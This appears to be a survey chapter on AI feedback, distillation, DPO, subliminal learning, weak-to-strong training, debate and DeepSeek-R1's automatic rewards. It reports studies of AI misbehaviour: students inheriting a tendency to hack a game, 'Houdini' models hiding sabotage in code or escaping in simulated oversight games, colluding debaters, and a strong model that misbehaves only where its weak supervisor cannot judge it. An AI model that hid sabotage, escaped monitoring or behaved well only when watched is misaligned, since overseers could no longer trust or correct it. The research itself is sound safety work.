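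Either way, the returns on extra labels diminish quickly. By the rough formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%, so the low price of AI labels is a smaller advantage than it seems. Aouad and colleagues also found that the pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. But random errors average out over many comparisons, while an AI judge's consistent preference for long answers does not. More labels from that judge will only teach the reward model to favour length more reliably.

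### Judging without the knowledge

The wifi example works because nearly every language model was trained on text that describes breaking into someone's network as wrong. Questions in chemistry or medicine often depend on facts that a general model never learned, and reviewing its answer does not supply them. Song and colleagues tested something close to this with trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model they tested answered 41% correctly, but filtering its own answers improved that by less than one percentage point, and the smaller models did no better.

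Small Sudoku puzzles gave a very different result. The same large model solved about 9% of them at first, and about 26% of the answers it kept were right, because checking a finished grid only requires following the rules. Smaller models gained nothing, even on Sudoku. Some scientific work, such as checking that a chemical equation balances, resembles Sudoku. Predicting whether a new compound will damage the liver is closer to trivia, and a model that cannot predict the damage is unlikely to notice when its own answer is wrong.

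The same weakness affects safety. A principle for choosing the less harmful of two answers is of little use if the judge does not recognise that one of them describes a dangerous reaction. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard, which requires the expensive labels that AI feedback was supposed to replace.

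## Zephyr: learning from a stronger model's answers

The small chat model Zephyr-7B is a well-documented example of distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, into an assistant without any human annotation. They aimed for alignment in the broad sense of helpful answers that fit what the user wants, and left safety for future work.

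### Answers and preferences from GPT models

The first step was SFT on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo played both user and assistant. A model trained on the full set made capitalisation errors and opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitalisation and filtered the set to about 200,000 conversations.

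The preferences came from UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four answers together and had to give reasons, which was meant to make the scores more consistent. Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's scores, took the best answer as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. Always using the worst answer would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

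GPT-4's scores agreed only moderately with human preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and across four sets of human comparisons it picked the answer people preferred in 66.8% of cases on average. Adding human preference data to the training raised this to 71.0%.

### Direct preference optimisation

The last step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual goal of RLHF. That goal is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best possible model under this goal multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

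r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy saved after SFT. Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It sums over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is then

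L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into the probability that the preferred answer wins, and the loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1. A larger β, which Zephyr set to 0.1, keeps the model closer to the reference.

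Take the earlier question about a wine stain, with the cold-water answer preferred to the hot iron. At the start both ratios are 1, the implied probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then triples the probability of the cold-water answer and halves that of the hot-iron answer:

0.1 × log 3 − 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ 0.110 + 0.069 = 0.179

The implied probability is now σ(0.179), or about 54.5%, and the loss is 0.608. To reach 90%, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes to each token can produce this shift, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Making each token of a 200-token answer about 12% more likely would be enough.

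Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO doesn't require generating new answers during training, so Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

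### Results and ablations

Tunstall and colleagues tested Zephyr on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and AlpacaEval, which counts wins against an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7 billion | 6.84 | n/a |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4% |
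| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.3% |

All of these models are now obsolete, but in 2023 it was striking that Zephyr compared well with Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and had learned from a great deal of human feedback. Zephyr was still much worse than the proprietary models at maths and coding.

The scores probably overstate Zephyr's ability. GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr and also graded both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models distilled from it and long answers, even when they are incorrect. UltraFeedback also contains every question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which Zephyr scored 57.4 and Llama 2 Chat scored 44.9.

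An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a method to see what each contributes, compared four ways of training the same base model:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model did not learn the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Training the model to imitate the answers GPT-4 rated highest made it worse, but training it to prefer them to rejected answers helped, so the comparisons provided useful information that the good answers alone did not. Tunstall and colleagues report a large gain from DPO on both tests, but on AlpacaEval the gain from one pass was smaller than the margin of error. The final model was trained for three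 passes. By then it ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which is a sign of overfitting, but its test scores had kept rising.

DPO does less for a model that is already a good assistant. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied DPO with UltraFeedback to three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already gone through alignment training. The models' average MT-Bench scores changed by between −0.14 and +0.12.

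### Generating the instructions

Language models can also write the questions for the teacher. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to generate factual questions in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They started with ten question–answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, then repeatedly showed ChatGPT a random five and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more. UltraFeedback took 10,000 of its prompts from Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder.

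In instruction backtranslation, a model guesses what request an existing passage would answer, so the answer is still human-written. This may suit specialised fields, where good text is easier to find than good questions. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, describes Web Reconstruction, which uses a web document either as the answer or as material for the instruction. Jiang's Lion method instead identifies instructions that the student handles badly and has the teacher write more like them.

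### Style and knowledge

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model, because it only has to learn how to present what it already knows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this hypothesis in *LIMA* and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most of them from online forums. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's for 43% of 300 prompts. It also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples written by another language model. Lin and colleagues, who developed the prompt-only method URIAL, found that alignment training mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, such as transitions and disclaimers.

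However, *LIMA* measured preferences, and people may prefer an answer for its style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such experiments show only that superficial methods work to some degree. Other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the argument with a definition. The complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a target score δ:

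C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program includes any training data, extra weights or prompts it needs. The hypothesis is then that pretraining makes the program short for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. In experiments on maths, translation and instruction-following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Pretrained models sometimes needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training made the programs much shorter. The hypothesis does not cover every task. If a model has never seen the measured toxicity of a set of compounds and cannot infer it, the program has to contain the measurements.

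Gudibande and colleagues separated style from knowledge more directly. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT, and crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. With more training data, the share of answers that used a list when ChatGPT did rose from 13% to 81%, and the share with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Factual accuracy fell, as scores on Natural Questions show:

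| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The last column is the best sign here that fine-tuning can improve a model's knowledge of a chosen area, but it is weak evidence that the models learned new facts. The 6,000 training examples had short answers like those in the test, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. Gudibande and colleagues themselves see fine-tuning mainly as a way of getting a model to use what it learned in pretraining. They warn that training a student on facts it does not know may teach it to guess. (The section on rbio1 covers the effects of SFT on biological models.)

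A model can acquire some of a stronger model's safety behaviour by imitating its style. Gudibande and colleagues' models became less toxic as they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. Zephyr was trained on data selected for helpfulness, and when asked for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a note that the message was for educational purposes. The *LIMA* training set included 13 refusals, and the resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it did worse when the harmful intent was implied. This is a concern for chemistry, where a dangerous request can look ordinary.

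### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also inherit traits that no reader would find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A teacher told to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output containing anything else. A student trained on the numbers then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

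The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the effect.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and found that the trait transferred best when the add-on was of intermediate size and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does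 not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

Other work suggests that the effect extends beyond a fondness for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, and students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. None of the students matched its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour can also make a student favour similar colours.

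*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the study most relevant to AI feedback. It trained a student only on the student's own answers, which a judge scored, and the student still picked up the judge's hidden preference through the scores. It detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. Self-rewarding training, where the judge and student are the same model, therefore seems more exposed to this transfer than Zephyr, which learned from GPT models but was built on Mistral. Using a different base model does not fully protect against it, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

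### The teacher as a ceiling

Gudibande and colleagues describe the teacher's abilities as a rough upper bound on what imitation can achieve. In their experiments, a larger base model helped far more than additional imitation data. Preference data raises this limit a little, because the teacher only has to recognise the better answer rather than write it, though this advantage shrinks as the student improves. Using several teachers can dilute any one teacher's biases, but it does not help with questions that none of them can answer.

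A developer building a small model for general conversation can nearly always find a stronger model to use as a teacher. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger teacher, and many developers in specialised fields can't find one even for a small model. For example, DeepSeek-R1 is a strong general reasoning model but had low accuracy as a chemistry teacher (see the section on ether0), so a student trained only to imitate it would learn a careful chemist's style but also many wrong answers.

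## Weak-to-strong training and debate: supervising a more capable model

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from labels produced by a weaker one, which reverses distillation. Researchers use it mainly as a stand-in for studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which cannot yet be tested directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Debate gives a weak judge arguments from capable models to work with, without making the judge itself more capable. Safety is the motive for both methods, but most of the evidence on them concerns accuracy, so it bears on alignment in the broad sense.

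### Measuring what weak labels can teach

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a larger model, the student, only on those labels. Finally, they trained a second copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling for what the student might achieve.

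Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A tiny improvement can still give a high PGR. For example, a rise from 60% to 61.5% under a ceiling of 62% also gives 0.75. Researchers need correct answers to calculate the ceiling, so they can measure PGR only on tasks that somebody can already grade.

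### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The largest models in the study used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The 22 language tasks consisted of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. On these tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

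On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Burns and colleagues improved these results with bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

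Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real alignment training, and it had the weakest results. The models predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. PGR improved by roughly 10–20 percentage points when the student first trained on the conversation text without the preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

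### Letting the student disagree

Their most effective change for language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions as well as the labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write it as

loss = CE( f, (1 − α)w + αs )

Here f is the student's probability for "yes", w is the supervisor's, and s is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as f moves away from the target on the right. The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, so s is 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 30%. The new target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65%, so the student becomes less sure but keeps its answer.

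The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, and on some data sets it made little difference or lowered accuracy. The method depends on the student being right when it is confident, which is more likely for pretrained models like these than for models that alignment training has already made less well calibrated.

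### Why the student can outperform its teacher

A student model with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this example to introduce an explanation based on complementary knowledge. The two models have different knowledge, so the student can learn from the teacher in areas where the teacher has more, and keep its own knowledge elsewhere.

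Burns and colleagues similarly expect weak labels to draw out abilities that the student already has. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate on the original large model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations. Full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82%.

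The supervisor's mistakes can also be hard to copy. Larger students agreed with these errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to memorise them. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simplified models that a student can beat its teacher in several ways. It can smooth over noise that the teacher fitted too closely, or have a structure that suits the task better. It can also learn easy features of the task from the teacher and supply the harder ones from its own pretraining. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), also theoretical, relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher.

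Systematic mistakes that are easy to learn are more dangerous. With unlimited data, a student trained in the plain way should reproduce its supervisor exactly, which gives a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw partial copying on all their tasks, and students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10%.

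When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, choosing when to stop training with correct answers instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. This advantage shrank to about 5 points with the confidence loss, which suggests that students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

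### Using weak labels selectively

Lang and colleagues use a weak label only where the student seems to need it. A classifier estimates the probability that the student can answer each question correctly. If the probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy, with PGR in brackets, for a 14-billion-parameter student supervised by GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

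| Training | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.9% (46%) | 65.9% (4%) | 72.0% (21%) |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% (61%) | 62.2% (−11%) | 73.4% (27%) |
| Selective labels | 83.3% (65%) | 68.6% (15%) | 75.1% (35%) |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective labels did best on all three tests, but most of the gap remained on two of them. On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. A stronger supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters raised the PGR of the selective method to 71%, 41% and 45%.

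The classifier learns from questions with known answers, so the method still needs some correct labels. Lang and colleagues report that it generalises to other subjects and to harder questions, which it would have to do to be useful on problems that nobody can grade.

### Transferring a change instead of an answer

A small model's answers may be worse than the student's, but the way training changed the small model can still be informative. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model by reinforcement learning and compare it with its earlier self. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

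log π_after(y|x) − log π_before(y|x)

This reward is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The larger student generates its own answers and trains on the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation uses the same link between a reward and a change in probabilities to fit a model to preferences without a separate reward model. Feng and colleagues use it to recover a reward from two versions of a model.

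On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, reinforcement learning raised the small teacher from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student that already scored 56.7% fell to about 50% when it imitated this teacher, but rose to 63.1% when it learned from the change that reinforcement learning had made in the teacher. A stronger student, Qwen3-4B, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Qwen3-1.7B, which started slightly below the trained teacher, rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight graphics processors. Feng and colleagues compare this with a similar result from direct reinforcement learning, which took at least a week on 32 processors.

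The small model had learned from automatic checks of its answers, so this method reuses reliable supervision more efficiently but does not show that weak judgement can replace it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) applies a related comparison to preference training. It generates training answers by favouring words that the weak model became more likely to use after alignment, and reports an average gain of about 16.5% over the base model on two tests of general assistance.

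### Weak models as critics

Criticism may demand less of a weak model than labelling, because a useful comment can simply point out a missing condition. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. With one attempt per question, the results were:

| Test | Strong model alone | After weak criticism |
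|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on AIME amounts to two problems out of 60. The comparison doesn't test the strong model revising its answer without criticism, so some of the improvement may come from the second try. When Jin and colleagues reused a comment that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the strong model got slightly fewer science questions right in 16 attempts than with no criticism.

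They then trained the strong model to answer as if it had received the criticism. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The training set included only comments that led to a revised answer verified as correct, so part of the supervision again came from correct answers. In 2026, AI agents also raised PGR by developing training methods themselves (see the section on automated alignment researchers).

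### Debate

In debate, two capable models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, because an opponent can expose the flaw in a false claim. For example, a judge might never find the bug in a long program but could confirm it if a debater supplied an input that makes the program fail.

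Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without opposition. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate did best in earlier experiments where the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage, so some of the benefit had come from quoting evidence.

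In their own experiments, the judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge then marked the solution right or wrong. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
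|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no benefit. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part. It tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Every strong model was better at checking solutions than at solving problems, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help.

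In the three successful pairings, judges' approval of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed 94 to 99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough, and it would take less compute.

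The judges' scores in these pairings came within three points of the critics' own, so the critic's verdict alone might have been nearly as good a label. The critics also gave their own opinion and had no assigned side to defend, so the experiments show that a weak judge can use a better-informed adviser, but they do not test an adviser that is trying to mislead it. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their two conditions as a hypothesis. They did not train a model on the resulting rewards or test open-ended tasks such as designing experiments.

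### Human judges and confirmation bias

People can also fail to check a capable model simply because they expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each person answered four questions, discussed them with a GPT-3.5 model and could then revise their answers. The model's own answers were right on three of the four, and participants knew it was usually but not always correct.

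Participants were 55% accurate before the conversation and 71% accurate after it. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers, in a simple form of debate. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, although in an exploratory analysis they helped when the model was wrong.

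Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer despite the model's wrong initial answer. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together useful information, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

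A second study gave people far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. Its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half also received the model's suggestions for what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

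An earlier experiment found that people working with a model could beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that participants had probably benefited from having some knowledge the model lacked. They could answer questions that required this knowledge themselves and defer to the model on the rest, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

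### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chances of successful supervision change with the difference in ability. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Models played both roles against one another, and their win rates gave each model separate Elo scores, G as a Guard and H as a Houdini. The probability that the Guard wins is

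P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, g, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's skill at a particular game, E, to follow three straight lines:

- E = E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁, because the model cannot yet play properly
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂
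- E = E₂ above g₂, because further ability no longer helps

The slope α measures how much general ability improves play. Results from a simple counting game showed all three stages, though some weaker models deviated. In the four oversight games, the comparison depends mainly on whether the Guard or the Houdini gains more from greater ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains from greater ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
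|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both, but the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Both, but the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | The Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a Guard who plays at random in the other games almost never wins. The debate result also varied with the questions. On one of the four data sets, greater ability made little difference to how well either judges or debaters performed.

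The success rates assume nested oversight with the best number of steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and both roles gain one game point per point of general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, so both succeed 58% of the time. If the game favours the Houdini, adding steps makes success less likely. In all four games, success generally fell as the capability gap widened.

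The percentages are less useful as forecasts of real oversight. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the longer chains from the fitted lines, assuming that the steps were independent and that the lines continued. The Houdinis were deceptive because they were prompted to be, and planning an escape in a story is different from carrying one out. The sabotage in the programs was often obvious to people, and more capable models were better at writing code that worked but no better at hiding the sabotage. None of the games tested whether supervision could train a better model, and Engels and colleagues list tests on RLHF as future work.

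### Shared errors and hidden knowledge

A weak supervisor cannot correct mistakes that the student also makes. *CritICL* (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes made by two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Seven of their ten most common kinds were the same, and the rank correlation across all kinds was 0.79. The models may still have failed on different questions, but their weaknesses were clearly related. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* raises the broader concern that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. This growing similarity reduces the complementary knowledge that helps a student exceed its teacher.

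Combining methods does not help if they all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper tentatively finds that weak-to-strong training shares almost all its failure modes with training on human or AI feedback. A sudden jump in capabilities could also leave the current model too weak to supervise the next. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude.

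Another objection is that the experiments make the student's task too easy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their large models' pretraining data probably included similar questions with good human answers. On many of the tasks, giving the largest models five examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the required knowledge was easy to elicit. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in human writing. The researchers offer some evidence against this objection from image recognition, where a strong model pretrained without category labels still outperformed its weak supervisor.

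Future student models may also imitate their supervisors more easily. Language models learn from so much human writing that a superhuman model could become very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small language models. The measured PGR may therefore be higher than human supervision would achieve.

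The most worrying case for safety is a strong model that behaves well only where its weak supervisor can judge it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tests for this by separating what the weak model knows from what only the strong model knows. In its drug-identification example, the strong model misbehaves on methamphetamine, which the weak model does not know about. A high average score on questions within the weak model's knowledge would not reveal this misbehaviour.

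### Non-specialists and scientific models

People without chemistry training who supervise a chemistry model are weak supervisors. Their labels may be enough to bring out textbook knowledge the model already has. On SciQ's science questions, a much larger model reached a PGR of 65% even with GPT-2 as its supervisor. But weak labels cannot supply facts that the people don't know and the model hasn't learned.

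A critic's objection can help when a non-specialist can check it, for example that a cited paper reports a different yield. Most people cannot check an objection that part of a molecule will not survive the next reaction. More research time may not solve this, because the freelancers with 20 minutes per question still did no better than the model they were checking. Before relying on such a team, a laboratory should test whether the team's judgements are more accurate than the model's answers alone.

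That test needs a set of questions with answers from experts or experiments. The same questions can show whether a critic finds errors better than the non-specialists do, and whether the non-specialists check the critic's claims. The set could be much smaller than a full training set, but it has to include questions that the non-specialists cannot answer. For safety, it should also include dangerous requests that they would not recognise. For example, a supervisor who knows the names of a few nerve agents can teach a model to refuse questions about them, but only someone who knows the ingredients can tell whether the model also refuses to help make the agents.

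## DeepSeek-R1: rewards from automatic checks

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with an experimental version, R1-Zero. Both learned mainly from verifiable rewards, which a model receives when an automatic check finds that its answer meets a stated condition, such as matching the known solution to a maths problem. The check requires no understanding of mathematics, so a confident wrong answer that might mislead a weak supervisor still fails. The checks align the model in the broad sense of training it to answer correctly, but R1 needed separate training for safety.

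Automatic checks spare people from judging the model's own attempts, which numbered more than five million for R1-Zero, but people still have to supply questions with known answers. R1's training set had 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic.

### Training R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped SFT. They suspected that training on human solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would limit the strategies the model tried.

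The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer in a marked section. A program compared each final answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. A second reward covered the format, but nothing rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. Training then made the higher-reward answers in each group more likely, and the updated model answered new questions.

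R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. A majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start.

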